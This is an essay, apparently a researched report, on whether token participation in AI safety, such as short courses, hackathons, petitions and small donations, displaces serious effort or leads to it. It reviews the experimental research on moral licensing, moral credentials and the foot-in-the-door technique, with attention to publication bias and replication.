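# Does token participation in AI safety work substitute for serious effort?

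## What token participation is, and what would count as a substitute

Token participation in AI safety means taking a small part in the effort to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, such as finishing a short course, spending a weekend at a hackathon (an event where teams build something within a short time limit), signing an open letter or giving fifty dollars. Many people who do this go no further, perhaps because they had nothing more to offer, or because the small act left them feeling they had done their share. Others do go further, and the first step may have led some of them to do so, while the rest were already going to.

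It matters a good deal which of these happens most often, because the field recruits through small acts. BlueDot Impact calls its free online courses the main entry point into AI safety. According to its *About us*, its first AI safety course had 400 participants in 2022, it trained 3,500 people in 2024, and by 2026 more than 10,000 had taken its courses. Apart Research treats its weekend hackathons as a first stage. *How Apart Research would use marginal funding to scale AI* describes people moving from hackathons to a research programme called Studio and then to a fellowship, with selection getting stricter along the way. If small acts reduce later commitment, the field is losing good people just as they enter it, and expanding the courses increases the loss. If small acts build commitment, they are a cheap way to recruit and there should probably be more of them.

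No published experiment appears to have measured this effect in AI safety. The evidence comes mostly from psychology and charitable giving, along with what training programmes publish about their graduates, and applying it to AI safety takes some care.

### What small acts cost

BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety* course is free and takes 30 hours. Participants spend five hours a day on it for six days or five hours a week for six weeks. Each unit combines two to three hours of reading and writing with a two-hour video discussion among about eight peers. A hackathon is slightly shorter and more concentrated. The London event for Apart Research's *The Technical AI Governance Challenge* ran from 9am to 9pm on 31 January and 1 February 2026, so participants could put in at most 24 hours. Teams competed for a $2,000 prize pool and for fast-track interviews for a job and two fellowships.

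Signing a public statement takes minutes. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a ban on developing AI far more capable than humans until there is scientific consensus on its safety and strong public support, had 71,390 signatures in July 2026. Making a small donation can be nearly as quick. AISafety.com's *Donation guide* (2025), whose lowest tier is $1 to $1,000, suggests that donors with between five minutes and an hour to spare give to a fund and let its grantmakers choose the projects.

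A token act is a contribution that requires little time, money or risk, whatever its motive. Signing a petition is a token act even if the signer believes in it completely. Serious effort is sustained and requires substantial time, money or risk, such as full-time work on AI safety or giving away a tenth of one's income.

Token participation and serious effort differ in degree. In *Get Involved*, the campaign group PauseAI orders its suggestions for supporters by the time they take, from petitions ("I have 5 minutes") through writing to a representative (an hour), attending a protest (a day) and volunteering (several days) to founding a local chapter or taking a paid job. No clear point on this list separates token acts from serious ones. Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, recommends a 30-hour course as one of the "best low commitment ways" to learn the subject.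 The course takes less than an ordinary working week, but far more effort than a click. A finding about people who clicked a button may therefore not hold for people who gave up six weeks of evenings.

The same act can also be a much bigger sacrifice for one person than for another. A gift of $1,000 is 1% of a $100,000 income and 10% of a $10,000 one. Signing a statement is likewise riskier for some people than for others. Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) reports on a statement in which employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help prepare for a slowdown in AI development. A copy of the signatory list in akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), captured the day before that report, has 1,134 entries. Almost a quarter of them (267) are anonymous, presumably because some signatories thought a public signature could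 hurt them at work. A member of the public who signs the superintelligence statement doesn't face that risk.

Small acts can also do some good directly, apart from any effect they have on the person afterwards. The Future of Life Institute wants its statement to create "common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures oppose a race to superintelligence. A well-known signatory contributes to that even if they never think about AI again. FAR.AI, a research organisation, promises donors in *Invest in a future where AI benefits everyone* that their money will go to its research projects, programmes and events, and a donation helps fund these whatever the donor does later.

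Hackathons also produce something directly, in the form of research reports. *Running the Bogota hub of Apart's Global South AI Safety*, an organiser's account of a 48-hour event in Colombia, reports that 33 people came on the first day and 25 of them submitted a report, most with no earlier experience of AI safety research. Twelve stayed until five in the morning to finish. The hub cost about $3,430, or $104 per person and $310 per finished report, not counting the organiser's unpaid time. But the organiser thinks the impact of such a weekend "comes mostly from what happens afterward", and has since worked on reunions, one-to-one conversations and guiding people towards further courses.

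The direct value of a token act is separate from its effect on later effort. Suppose someone gives $50 to a safety fund, feels they have contributed, and so skips a $200 gift they would have made next year. The $50 was useful, but the fund is still $150 worse off. Or suppose a petition changes no policy, but a few of its signatories get interested and end up working in the field. The petition had no direct value but was still worth running. So showing that signatures achieve nothing doesn't show that they displace anything, and a charity may spend small gifts well even if those gifts crowd out larger ones.

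### Substitution, escalation and selection

Substitution occurs when a token act causes a person to contribute less later than they otherwise would have, and escalation occurs when it causes them to contribute more. Selection means that people who do the token act already differed from those who don't, so their later behaviour would differ even if the act had no effect.

The first two definitions depend on what the same people would otherwise have done, and nobody can observe that counterfactual. Someone who signs a petition and never does anything else has not substituted the signature for serious effort if they would have done nothing anyway.

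Suppose a thousand people complete an AI safety course, and 200 of them work in the field two years later. Whether that is a good result depends on how many of the thousand would have been working in the field without the course.

| Would have worked in the field anyway | Work in the field after the course | Net effect of the course |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 200 | 50 people lost (substitution) |
| 200 | 200 | no change |
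| 150 | 200 | 50 people gained (escalation) |

The course's organisers see 200 in every row. They could interview all 200, collect grateful testimonials and still not know which row applies. BlueDot reports that it has trained more than 10,000 people and that hundreds of them now work on making AI go well. The second figure shows where alumni are now, but it is consistent with all three rows.

An obvious remedy is to compare the course-takers with people who never took the course, and this is where selection causes trouble. Suppose that of a thousand otherwise similar engineers who never applied, 40 work in AI safety two years later. The gap is 160 people, and it looks like a triumph for the course. But people who sign up for 30 hours of AI safety reading were interested in AI safety already. If 200 of them would have entered the field anyway, all 160 of the gap is selection. If 250 would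 have, selection accounts for 210 and the course subtracted 50, so a programme can drive people away and still have alumni who outdo everyone else. If 150 would have, selection accounts for 110 and the course for the other 50. In general, with *C* standing for the number who would have entered anyway, the gap splits into two parts:

(200 − 40) = (*C* − 40) + (200 − *C*)

The first term on the right-hand side is selection, and the second is the effect of the course. Data on alumni and outsiders give the 200 and the 40, but not *C*.

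The course could have changed people's careers even if its net effect was zero. It might have brought in 30 people who would have stayed in ordinary software jobs, and satisfied the curiosity of 30 others who would otherwise have made the move. Escalation and substitution would then both have happened, in different people, and cancelled out in the total. The people lost might also have been the strongest candidates and the people gained the weakest, which a headcount would not show either.

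The cleanest way to estimate *C* is to assign the token act at random. If organisers had 2,000 suitable applicants and admitted half of them by lottery, the two halves would have similar talent and prior commitment on average, so the thousand rejected would show roughly what the thousand admitted would have done without the course. Psychologists have run many small experiments like this. They assign some people to do or recall a good deed and others to do something neutral, then give everyone a chance to help.

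### How to read the experiments

Experimenters measure helping in different units, such as dollars, minutes, or points on a seven-point scale. To compare studies, they convert the results into an effect size, written *d* (or *g*, which includes a small correction for sample size). The effect size is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individuals spread around the average. Coe (2002), in *It's the Effect Size, Stupid*, describes an experiment in which 38 children listened to a story and answered 20 questions about it, half of them at 9 a.m. and half at 3 p.m. The morning group averaged 15.2 correct answers and the afternoon group 17.9, with a standard deviation of 3.3, so the effect size is (17.9 − 15.2) / 3.3, or about 0.8.

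An effect of 0.8 standard deviations is easier to understand as the chance that a random person from the higher-scoring group outscores a random person from the other group. If scores in both groups follow bell curves of the same width, that chance is Φ(*d*/√2), where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a given point. The √2 is there because the difference between two random people's scores varies more than either score does. The chance is 50% with no effect, and about 54% with *d* = 0.13, 59% with 0.31, and 68% with 0.65. For the children's effect of 0.8, it is 71%.

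Suppose experimenters have half their participants sign a petition, then invite everyone to volunteer. The non-signers offer more time on average, with *d* = 0.31. A random non-signer would then offer more time than a random signer about 59 times in 100. If the standard deviation were eight hours, non-signers would offer about two and a half hours more on average.

By a common convention, an effect size of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Lakens (2013), in *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, calls these labels arbitrary and gives the example of a programme that reliably reduces suicides, which anyone would want even if its effect were only 0.1. Small effects matter in recruitment too, because a slight average push in either direction adds up when thousands of people a year take the same course.

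The chance figure compares two people drawn at random and may reveal little else, as *Confusions about inference prediction and probability of superiority* (2023) points out. A figure of 59% does not mean that the petition affected 59% of signers, since everyone might have offered slightly less or a few might have dropped out altogether. Calculating the figure from *d* also assumes that scores follow a bell curve. Perugini, Calignano and Pastore (2026), in *Not normal*, simulated thousands of pairs of samples and found that the result can be badly off when scores are lopsided or one group is much more spread out than the other. Contributions to a cause are very lopsided, since most people give nothing and a handful give their careers. The percentages are best treated as rough guides to laboratory results, and no formula converts them into a number of AI safety researchers gained or lost.

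A bigger worry is whether the published effect sizes are right. Positive results are published more often than null ones, and this publication bias inflates published averages even when every researcher is honest. Suppose a good deed reduces later helping, with a true effect of 0.1, and many laboratories test this with 40 people in each group. Estimates from groups that small vary widely, and an estimate must reach about 0.45 to pass the usual test of statistical significance. If journals print only significant results, every paper that reports the expected effect will overstate it more than fourfold. Averaging the papers does not correct this, because the studies that would lower the average were not published.

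Larger samples reduce the problem, but a study needs very large ones to detect small effects. For an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.31, it needs about 165 people in each group. For an effect of 0.13, it needs about 930 in each.

One check is a direct replication, in which researchers repeat an earlier study's procedure as closely as they can on new participants, preferably many more of them. Van Zwet et al. (2023), writing about clinical trials, define an "exact replication" statistically, as a second study with the same underlying effect and the same precision, and hence the same power (the chance of detecting the effect). Power is often modest. If a study only just reached significance, an exact repeat has about an even chance of doing so again, even if the first estimate was perfectly correct. One small failed replication is therefore weak evidence against an effect, while a failure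 with ten times the original sample is much stronger evidence.

Replications can also suffer from publication bias if journals prefer the surprising ones. Registered reports address this by having journals accept a study before its data exist. Researchers submit their question, procedure and planned analysis, and reviewers criticise the plan before the journal accepts it. A null result is then published on the same terms as a positive one, and readers will notice if the researchers depart from the plan by trying several analyses and keeping the one that worked. When a registered report with a large sample disagrees with an average of older, smaller studies, the registered report usually deserves more weight, at least on the narrow question of whether the laboratory effect exists.

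## The view that a small contribution excuses people from a larger one

A person who signs an open letter on AI risk and then ignores a call for volunteers may feel that the signature was enough. Psychologists use the term "moral licensing" for the idea that doing a good deed makes people behave less well afterwards. If this holds in AI safety, token contributions make people less likely to make serious ones.

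People can hold this view without assuming that anyone is cynical. Doing good takes time, effort and money, and nobody can do all of it. In Live Science's *Saints & Sinners Both Find Moral Balance*, Rumen Iliev, one of the psychologists behind an early licensing study, explains that people who put all their time and money into doing good "wouldn't be able to function". So everyone needs some way of deciding when they have done enough. If most people go by whether they feel like a decent person, a small act that produces that feeling will stop them as surely as a large one. A course on the dangers of AI might produce it rather well, because the course is tiring and the subject is grave, but a participant who finishes it has usually not yet made anything safer.

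### Credits and credentials

Merritt, Effron and Monin (2010), in *Moral Self-Licensing*, distinguish two ways a small contribution could excuse someone from a larger one. Suppose a software engineer gives $200 to an AI safety fund, and a month later a friend asks the engineer to spend three weekends helping with a safety conference.

With moral credits, the gift works like a deposit in a bank account. The engineer thinks a good person would help with the conference and knows that refusing is a small failing, but the balance covers it. Each refusal reduces the balance, and after a few more the engineer has to do something good again or feel guilty.

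With moral credentials, the $200 gift is evidence about the engineer's character. Refusing to give three weekends could mean that the engineer doesn't care about AI risk, or just that three weekends is a lot to ask. The gift seems to rule out the first explanation, so the refusal doesn't count as a failing. The same reasoning will apply equally well to another refusal next month.

| | Moral credits | Moral credentials |
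|---|---|---|
| How the person sees the later lapse | Wrong, but paid for | Not wrong |
| How they feel about themselves afterwards | Somewhat worse | No worse |
| How many lapses one good deed covers | A limited number | Any number, if each has an innocent explanation |
| Where the good deed counts | Any part of life | Mainly the same part of life |
| Whether it can excuse a blatant wrong | Yes | No |

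The difference between credits and credentials matters for recruitment. If course graduates are using up credits, the credits should eventually run out and the graduates become available again, and some of their lapses will happen elsewhere in their lives, without harming AI safety. (By the same logic, giving to a malaria charity could excuse someone from AI safety work.) If they are relying on credentials, they could go on for years feeling like part of the field without doing any more AI safety work. Credentials only excuse ambiguous lapses, and declining to do more is nearly always ambiguous, since people really are busy and have rent to pay.

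Merritt and colleagues think both processes exist, but concede that most of the experiments up to 2010 fit either one. Their best evidence for distinguishing them is an experiment by Effron and Monin on how people judge others. Participants read about an executive who promoted five white employees and passed over two black ones. When his motive was unclear, a record of recruiting minorities made participants less likely to see the decision as discrimination, as the credentials version predicts. When his good record was in a different area from the offence, participants still condemned him less but admitted that he had done wrong, which looks more like credits. The record did not protect him when he was openly racist after campaigning for minority recruitment, because participants thought he was a hypocrite. However, people may not judge themselves the way they judge an executive in a story.

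### The founding experiments

Monin and Miller (2001) set out to show in *Moral Credentials and the Expression of Prejudice* that people speak more freely once they have proved they aren't prejudiced. In their first study of 200 Princeton students, some judged five crude statements about "most women", such as that most women are not really smart. Others judged the same statements about "some women", which are harder to reject, and a third group skipped this step. The "most" group rejected an average of 4.15 of the five statements, and the "some" group rejected 2.49.

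All the students then imagined running a small cement company that needed someone to negotiate with builders, and said whether the job suited one sex better. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant no difference and higher numbers favoured a man, the "most" group averaged 4.8, the "some" group 4.3 and the third group 4.5. Only the men showed the effect, averaging 5.1 after rejecting the "most" statements. Another 39 men read the statements but rated only how ambiguous they were. This didn't affect their answers about the job, so just reading sexist remarks doesn't seem to explain the result.

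The second study is closer to a token act. Monin and Miller had 132 students choose one of five applicants for a consulting job. One applicant, the star, had the best grades and came from the most prestigious university. The star was a white woman or a black man for some students and a white man for the rest, while the other four applicants were always white men. More than 83% of students picked the star. They then answered either the cement company question or a similar one about hiring an officer for a police force with racist staff. Students who had been able to pick a woman or a black man leaned further towards a man or a white officer (4.8 against 4.4). A rough conversion from the reported test statistic gives an effect size of a little over 0.4, which means a random student from this group would favour the man or the white officer more strongly than a random student from the other group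 about 62 times in 100.

This is relevant to small contributions because the first choice proved so little. Anyone who wanted the best consultant would have picked the star, whatever they thought of women or black people. Monin and Miller compare the result to tokenism in companies that advertise their few minority employees, and describe people treating "a molehill's worth of goodwill" as proof of great virtue. If credentials work that way, a signature may make people feel as free to do less afterwards as a year of volunteering does.

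A third study, of thirty students in three groups, tested whether the students were only managing their reputations. In one group, a second experimenter knocked on the door after the first task and handed out the police question, so the students believed that whoever read their second answer would know nothing about the first. They favoured a white officer about as much (4.8) as students who had the same experimenter throughout (4.9), and more than students without credentials (4.2). The licence apparently worked by changing how they saw themselves. This evidence is thin, with about ten people per group, but it bears on AI safety because many small acts there are private. Finishing an online course could change how a person feels about doing nothing next year, even if nobody else knows about the course.

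These students only expressed a preference about a hypothetical job, though, and had no chance to help anybody. Sachdeva, Iliev and Medin (2009) studied generosity in *Sinning Saints and Saintly Sinners*. According to Yong's *Our moral thermostat* (2009), they told 46 students that the study was about handwriting. Each student copied out nine words and used them all in a story about themselves. The words were flattering ("caring", "generous"), unflattering ("greedy", "selfish") or neutral ("book", "keys"). The experimenters later asked each student whether they would like to make a small donation to a charity of their choice.

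| Words in the story | Average donation | Time running the filters |
|---|---|---|
| Flattering | $1.07 | 56% |
| Neutral | $2.71 | 67% |
| Unflattering | $5.30 | 73% |

The last column comes from another experiment, in which 46 students imagined managing a factory. The other managers had agreed to run expensive pollution filters 60% of the time, and the students chose how long to run their own. Between the two experiments, Sachdeva and her colleagues had 39 students write about either themselves or someone they knew. Flattering words reduced donations only when students wrote about themselves ($1.11, against $5.56 with unflattering words). This suggests that the effect came from how students saw themselves rather than from simply thinking about kindness.

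The abstract leads with a comparison that mixes two effects. The flattering group gave a fifth as much as the unflattering group, but people who have just described themselves as greedy may give extra to make up for it. Licensing is the gap between the flattering and neutral groups, which is $1.64 of the total $4.23 gap. Blanken, van de Ven and colleagues (2014), in *Three Attempts to Replicate the Moral Licensing Effect*, put the licensing gap at an effect size of 0.62, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.11 to 1.35. Each group had only 14 to 17 students, so the data are compatible with a very large effect and also with none. Their own three attempts did not reproduce the effect, and an entry in FORRT's replication database, *Moral credentials and the expression of prejudice*, also records a failed replication of Monin and Miller's study.

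The students in the flattering group hadn't done anything good, either; they had only described themselves as good people. Merritt and colleagues cite other experiments in which people hadn't done a good deed. In one, by Khan and Dhar, people who imagined agreeing to help a fellow student for a few hours then gave less of their $2 payment to charity. In another, by Tanner and Carlson, people who first estimated how likely they would be to give blood in an ideal world then gave much lower estimates for the real world than people who were asked only about the real world. If good intentions are enough to make people feel excused, telling friends that one plans to work on AI safety someday would be enough too.

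Licensing can't explain everything, since some people sign a petition and go on to organise marches. According to Yong, Sachdeva wanted to know why many activists drop out after cursory participation while others become more fervent. She suggested that people excuse themselves from doing more once they meet their own moral standards, so those with higher standards last longer. She also suggested that a habitual act feels like less of a sacrifice and so earns less of a licence. Merritt and colleagues point to commitment instead. In a study they describe, Democrats who had just endorsed Barack Obama divided money between an organisation serving a white community and one serving a black community. Those who scored higher on a measure of prejudice gave more to the white organisation than a comparison group that had endorsed John Kerry. Those who scored lower leaned slightly the other way. If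 a similar pattern held in AI safety, a first course would put off the half-interested participants, whom recruiters presumably most need to win over, but not the keenest ones.

### Good and bad deeds over a day

Laboratory experiments give people two unusual tasks within an hour. Hofmann, Wisneski and colleagues (2014), in *Morality in everyday life*, looked for licensing outside the laboratory. They recruited 1,252 adults in the United States and Canada and signalled them by smartphone five times a day for three days, at random moments between 9am and 9pm. Each time, participants said whether in the past hour they had done, been the target of, witnessed or heard about a moral or immoral act. Of the 13,240 reports, 28.9% mentioned one.

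People who had done a good deed earlier in the day were less likely than average to do another that day and more likely to do a bad one, as moral licensing predicts. People who had received a good deed were more likely to do one later.

The sample is far larger than in the founding experiments and the setting is more natural, but nobody assigned the good deeds at random, and the drop in later ones could simply arise because people often plan their good deeds. Someone who planned to visit a lonely uncle on Sunday morning probably hasn't planned a second visit that day. The first deed then predicts fewer good deeds for the rest of the day even if the visitor's motivation hasn't changed. The same could easily happen with AI safety hackathons, where people set aside one weekend and have other plans for the next.

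Planning doesn't obviously explain why bad deeds became more likely, so the objection undermines only part of the evidence. The evidence is also limited because the comparisons cover a single day. Someone who does a good deed on Sunday morning and is short-tempered that evening may be back to normal on Monday, whereas people take months to decide whether to change careers.

### How the idea reached AI safety

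People interested in AI safety have discussed moral licensing almost from the start. Much of the field grew out of LessWrong, a forum on reasoning and ethics that the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009. That year the psychiatrist Scott Alexander, writing as Yvain, published a post there about moral licensing, *Doing your good deed for the day*.

Alexander's essay begins with an experiment on green shopping by Nina Mazar and Chen-Bo Zhong. Students who rated environmentally friendly products in an online shop later shared more money with a stranger than students who rated ordinary products. But students who chose $25 worth of goods from a green shop shared less than those who chose from an ordinary one, and in a further experiment green shoppers lied more often to earn money. Students were assigned to shops at random, so the results can't be explained by the kind of person who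 likes green products.

Alexander concludes that if good deeds use up a limited supply of "moral fiber", then anything that makes people feel moral without doing any good is harmful, because it wastes the supply. Alexander calls such activities moral sinkholes, adapting a complaint by the theologian Richard Beck that churchgoers treat waiting staff badly at Sunday lunch. The examples include joining a Facebook group against world hunger, taking a college course on the struggles of the poor, and raising awareness of a problem but not of any practical solution. Similar activities focused on AI make up a good share of the ways people enter AI safety.

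As a remedy, Alexander tries to count only actual donations as charity, and he thinks people should get less praise for slightly moral acts. He admits that this is extreme, and that it stopped working when he went back to school and had no income to donate. He ends the essay by joking that he has already done his part by writing it.

Not all readers were convinced. One had worked Sundays in a restaurant for four years and had never noticed the churchgoers behaving badly. Their mother, a waitress for 30 years, hadn't either. Others pointed out that the satisfaction of a good deed may fade within hours. If so, a weekend course would no longer reduce people's motivation to do more by the time they applied for a job.

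Yudkowsky (2009) had taken a more relaxed view of small good deeds that April, in *Purchase Fuzzies and Utilons Separately*. He divides what people get from charity into warm feelings ("fuzzies"), status, and good actually done, which he measures in imaginary units called utilons. He thinks people who try to get all three from one act will do badly at each. He advises a new billionaire to give $10,000 anonymously to a struggling student for the warm feeling and $100,000 to something fashionable for the status, and then to choose the most effective charity with "absolute cold-blooded calculation". He says spending on utilons should be at least 20 times spending on fuzzies.

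Yudkowsky uses small good deeds to restore his willpower for his main work. He describes knocking on a stranger's door to say that their car boot was open, and finding that this had that effect. The deed is useful so long as he counts it as fuzzies (the feeling of having helped) and doesn't subtract it from the utilons (actual good) he owes. Alexander would rather people stopped getting moral satisfaction from such acts. Both accept that feeling one has helped is a poor guide to having helped, and both rely on people to keep track honestly of what they have contributed. Neither offers evidence that people can do this. Yudkowsky says only that it works for him, and that others may differ.

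The 20-to-1 rule is more practical for AI safety than it may sound. Someone who works full time on the problem can sign as many letters as they like, since the letters are a tiny part of what they do, but someone who only signs a letter has put all their effort into fuzzies.

### Offsets and safety-minded staff at AI companies

Two more recent worries concern people who do capabilities research, which makes AI systems more powerful. Nobody has supported either worry with data on what these people would otherwise have done.

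One example comes from a proposal that employees of AI companies donate to AI safety to offset the harm their work may do, much as some travellers pay for carbon offsets. Employees would pledge either a share of their income or an amount matched to the estimated damage. Supporters hope this would raise a lot of money, because the companies pay well and spending on capabilities is far larger than spending on safety. They also recognise that donors might treat the pledge as permission to continue work that may be harmful.

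Suppose an engineer at an AI company earns $300,000 and pledges a tenth of it to safety organisations, and the pledge eases their conscience enough that they stay four years longer. In those years, the safety organisations receive $120,000 and the company keeps the engineer's work. Counting only the donations would make the pledge look like a success. Giving a tenth of one's income is serious effort by any ordinary standard, so if licensing happens here, it isn't limited to token acts.

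The size of the pledge matters more if people are using credits. Nobody knows what a fair offset would cost, and some guesses are as high as a full salary or more. If it were a full salary, an engineer who gave a tenth and thought that was enough would be nine-tenths short. The amount hardly matters with credentials, because donors reason that giving to AI safety proves they care about it, so whatever they do at work must be acceptable. A $500 donation might prove this to them as well as a $30,000 one.

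Some critics reject offsetting altogether, arguing that the law doesn't let people pay to offset a murder, and that helping to build something that could kill everyone is closer to murder than to taking a flight. Supporters reply that most people don't see capabilities work that way, and that governments already charge companies for pollution. A narrower criticism is that donors who love the causes they fund have another reason to keep earning and to do whatever their employer asks. One suggested fix is for staff to give everything above about $100,000 a year to a charity they don't care about, so that a high salary no longer influences them. This would also remove most of the warm feeling they get from giving, and perhaps the moral licence that comes with it.

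The second worry is that people who take capabilities jobs because they care about safety will feel pressure to justify the job, and will start telling themselves and others that their work is relevant to safety when it isn't. Advisers have sometimes encouraged such people to take these jobs, hoping they will improve a company from inside. But a company could fill up with concerned employees, and everyone would feel reassured by their concern while little safety work got done. People who make this argument usually exempt junior researchers who are learning skills they will later use on safety.

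Here the person's concern acts as the credential, so they don't need an earlier good deed. The concern changes how they interpret an ambiguous job, just as picking the star applicant changed how the students in Monin and Miller's study interpreted their own preference for a white police officer. The credential may also persuade outsiders, as when a company points to its few minority employees.

However, people may decide to do something questionable before they do the good deed, which is the reverse of the order that licensing assumes. *The strategic pursuit of moral credentials* (Merritt, Effron and colleagues, 2012) found that people who expected to do something that might look racist, such as turning down a black job candidate, first tried to appear unprejudiced. An engineer who has already decided to accept a capabilities job might likewise take a safety course or make a donation beforehand.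 Course graduates would then take capabilities jobs more often than expected, even if the course had changed nobody's mind.

One proposed check on self-justification is to ask people how their work is supposed to help. In an analogy from climate research, a biologist who studies the roots of one arbitrary tree species may say that the work seems relevant somehow, while another has estimated the chance of soon finding a bacterium that could safely remove carbon from the air. The second answer could be wrong, but a colleague could argue with it. A vague answer from an AI researcher would be a reason to doubt that the work helps with safety, but it wouldn't show that the researcher was ever likely to do anything more useful.

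## The view that a small contribution leads to a larger one

The engineer who gave $200 to an AI safety fund might agree to help with the conference because of the gift. Having donated once, the engineer has some reason to think of AI safety as their cause, and refusing the friend would seem inconsistent with that. Psychologists call this pattern, in which one good deed makes further good deeds more likely, "moral consistency". If it is common in AI safety, the field should want as many people as possible to sign, donate and take short courses, as long as somebody then asks them for more.

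### The foot in the door

In 1966 the psychologists Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser published two experiments on what they called the foot-in-the-door technique, asking for a small favour first and a large one later. In the first experiment, they telephoned women in Palo Alto, California, and asked them to answer eight questions about the soaps they used. Three days later the caller rang back and asked whether five or six men could spend two hours going through the cupboards and listing every household product. Of the women who had answered the questions, 53% agreed, compared with 33% of those who had agreed to answer but never had to, and 22% of those who received only the second call. Each group had 36 women.

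The second experiment is closer to AI safety than the one about soap, because its small favours served a moral cause. The favours were to sign a petition and to display a three-inch window sign, for either safe driving or keeping California beautiful. Two weeks later a different person asked the same residents to put a large, ugly sign reading "Drive Carefully" on their front lawn.

| First request | Agreed to the large sign |
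|---|---|
| Small sign about safe driving | 76% |
| Petition about safe driving | 48% |
| Small sign about keeping California beautiful | 48% |
| Petition about keeping California beautiful | 47% |
| None | 17% |

Signing something about one subject apparently made people almost three times as likely to agree, two weeks later, to do something inconvenient for a stranger about a different subject. That would be encouraging for anyone collecting signatures on AI risk. But each group had only 19 to 25 people, so the 47% who agreed after signing were nine people, and the 17% who agreed without signing were four. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 4 to 58 percentage points.

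### The later record

Later experiments, with more than 3,000 participants in total, give a better idea of the size of the effect. *Influences of Past Moral Behavior on Future Behavior* (Ferguson, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2024) combined 37 results from foot-in-the-door experiments in which both requests were for help with something worthwhile. People who had received the small request were more willing to grant the large one, with an average effect size of 0.44 (95% confidence interval 0.29 to 0.59). With an effect of that size, a random person from the first group would be more willing than a random person from the comparison group about 62% of the time. The oldest study in the set dates from 1972, so the average doesn't include Freedman and Fraser, whose result for the California petition converts to an effect size of roughly 0.8.

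The results also vary from study to study by more than chance would explain. Ferguson and colleagues estimate that the true effects have a standard deviation of 0.35. If these effects follow a bell curve, about one setup in ten would have an effect of zero or less.

Most of these experiments are as small as the ones on licensing. Half had 74 participants or fewer. With 37 people in each group, slightly more than half of studies would miss a true effect of 0.44, so a literature full of successes suggests that failed studies may be missing. Ferguson and colleagues ran two statistical checks for missing studies. One found no sign of them. The other found some, but adjusting for them raised the average effect to 0.47. Ferguson and colleagues still don't rule out an overestimate. All the unpublished results they collected came from other kinds of experiment, because the foot-in-the-door work is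 older and its abandoned studies are harder to trace.

Direct replications have been less successful. *The Foot-in-the-Door Phenomenon 40 and 50 Years Later* describes a repeat of Freedman and Fraser's procedure in Poland and Ukraine, first in 2003 and again in 2013. The technique worked in Ukraine in 2003 but had no significant effect in the other three tests. Compliance also fell over the decade, and an effect is harder to detect when hardly anyone grants the second request. According to the paper, no later study has found an effect as large as the original.

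Foot-in-the-door results also differ from other research on good deeds. Ferguson and colleagues found an average effect of about zero across 109 results from other experiments, in which people did, recalled or imagined something good and then had a chance to do something else good. They suggest that the tasks may explain the difference, since a foot-in-the-door experimenter always asks for help twice and always asks for more the second time. They also raise the possibility that each group of researchers published what it expected to find. Every study in their collection from before 2001 used the foot-in-the-door method. Researchers in those years may have found cases of licensing but left them unpublished until Monin and Miller named the effect.

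If the tasks explain the difference, foot-in-the-door experiments are the better guide to AI safety, because recruitment works in much the same way: someone makes a small but real contribution, and days or weeks later an organiser asks for a bigger one of a similar kind. However, the large requests in the experiments were for a few hours or for space on a lawn, and no researchers have asked participants to change jobs.

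These experiments work only if nearly everyone accepts the first request. If only half did, the people who accepted would be unusually helpful to begin with, and comparing them with people who received no request would measure that difference rather than the effect of accepting. Heger and Slonim (2021) avoided the problem by changing the default, meaning what happens to people's money if they make no choice. If a default in favour of giving gets 60 people in 100 to donate today instead of 40, and 36 to donate later instead of 30, the 20 extra gifts today have produced six extra gifts later. This calculation assumes that the default affects later giving only through the first gift, and Heger and Slonim report that later giving depended on the choice to give rather than on the default itself. In their data, giving now raised the probability of giving later by between 66% and 200%. An increase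 of 66% would take someone from a 30% chance of giving again to about 50%. This is some of the best causal evidence for consistency, although it concerns repeated gifts and not larger ones.

### Why people might carry on

One explanation comes from self-perception theory, which the psychologist Daryl Bem developed. It holds that people who are unsure of their own attitudes infer them partly from their behavior, as an observer would. A student who has spent six weeks of evenings reading about AI risk concludes that they must take it seriously, and then acts accordingly. As Ferguson and colleagues point out, this is close to the reasoning behind moral credentials. In both accounts, people draw a flattering conclusion about themselves from a good deed, but with moral credentials they then feel no need to live up to it.

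If the theory is right, an act should have less influence when people can attribute it to something else, such as money. Burger and Caldwell (2003), in *The Effects of Monetary Incentives and Labeling on the Foot-in-the-Door Effect*, paid some people a dollar to sign a petition about homelessness and asked others to sign for nothing. The paid signers were less likely to see themselves as altruistic, and two days later fewer of them agreed to work on a canned food drive. Hackathon prizes and fellowship stipends could have the same drawback, although stipends also let people take part who couldn't otherwise afford to.

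Self-perception may also affect some people more than others. In an experiment in *Self-Concept Clarity and the Foot-In-The-Door Procedure* (Burger and Guadagno, 2003), students signed a letter to the president about aid for the homeless and got a phone call a few days later about a food drive. Students with a clear and stable sense of themselves were more likely to help if they had signed the letter, which is the usual foot-in-the-door effect, but students with a vaguer sense of themselves didn't show it. Many people who take an introductory course are presumably still deciding what to do with their lives, so they may be more like the second group.

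Dolinski, a Polish psychologist, raises a more basic objection. In two simple studies, he found that people normally face several requests a day, granting some and refusing others. A woman who answered questions about soap has probably refused someone else's request within days, so it isn't obvious why her answers should define her. A 30-hour course at least stands out more from the week's other favours than a signature does.

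Commitment is a slightly different explanation, because it doesn't require people to learn anything about themselves. Someone who has told friends and colleagues that they are moving into AI safety would be embarrassed to stop, and someone who has given up a holiday for a hackathon may not want the sacrifice to be wasted. People may also want to look consistent to whoever is asking them to do more.

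The wish to look consistent can't fully explain the effect, since in Freedman and Fraser's second experiment a different person made the large request. *When Manipulation Backfires* (Chartrand, Pinckert and Burger, 1999) varied who made the large request and when. The small request raised compliance when a different person made the large one, either immediately or two days later, and when the same person made it two days later. It lowered compliance when the same person made the large request immediately. An organiser who asks for volunteers right after a course's closing session might do better to wait a few days. Across the wider set of good-deed experiments, Ferguson and colleagues found no reliable difference between studies where both acts had the same audience and studies where each had a different one.

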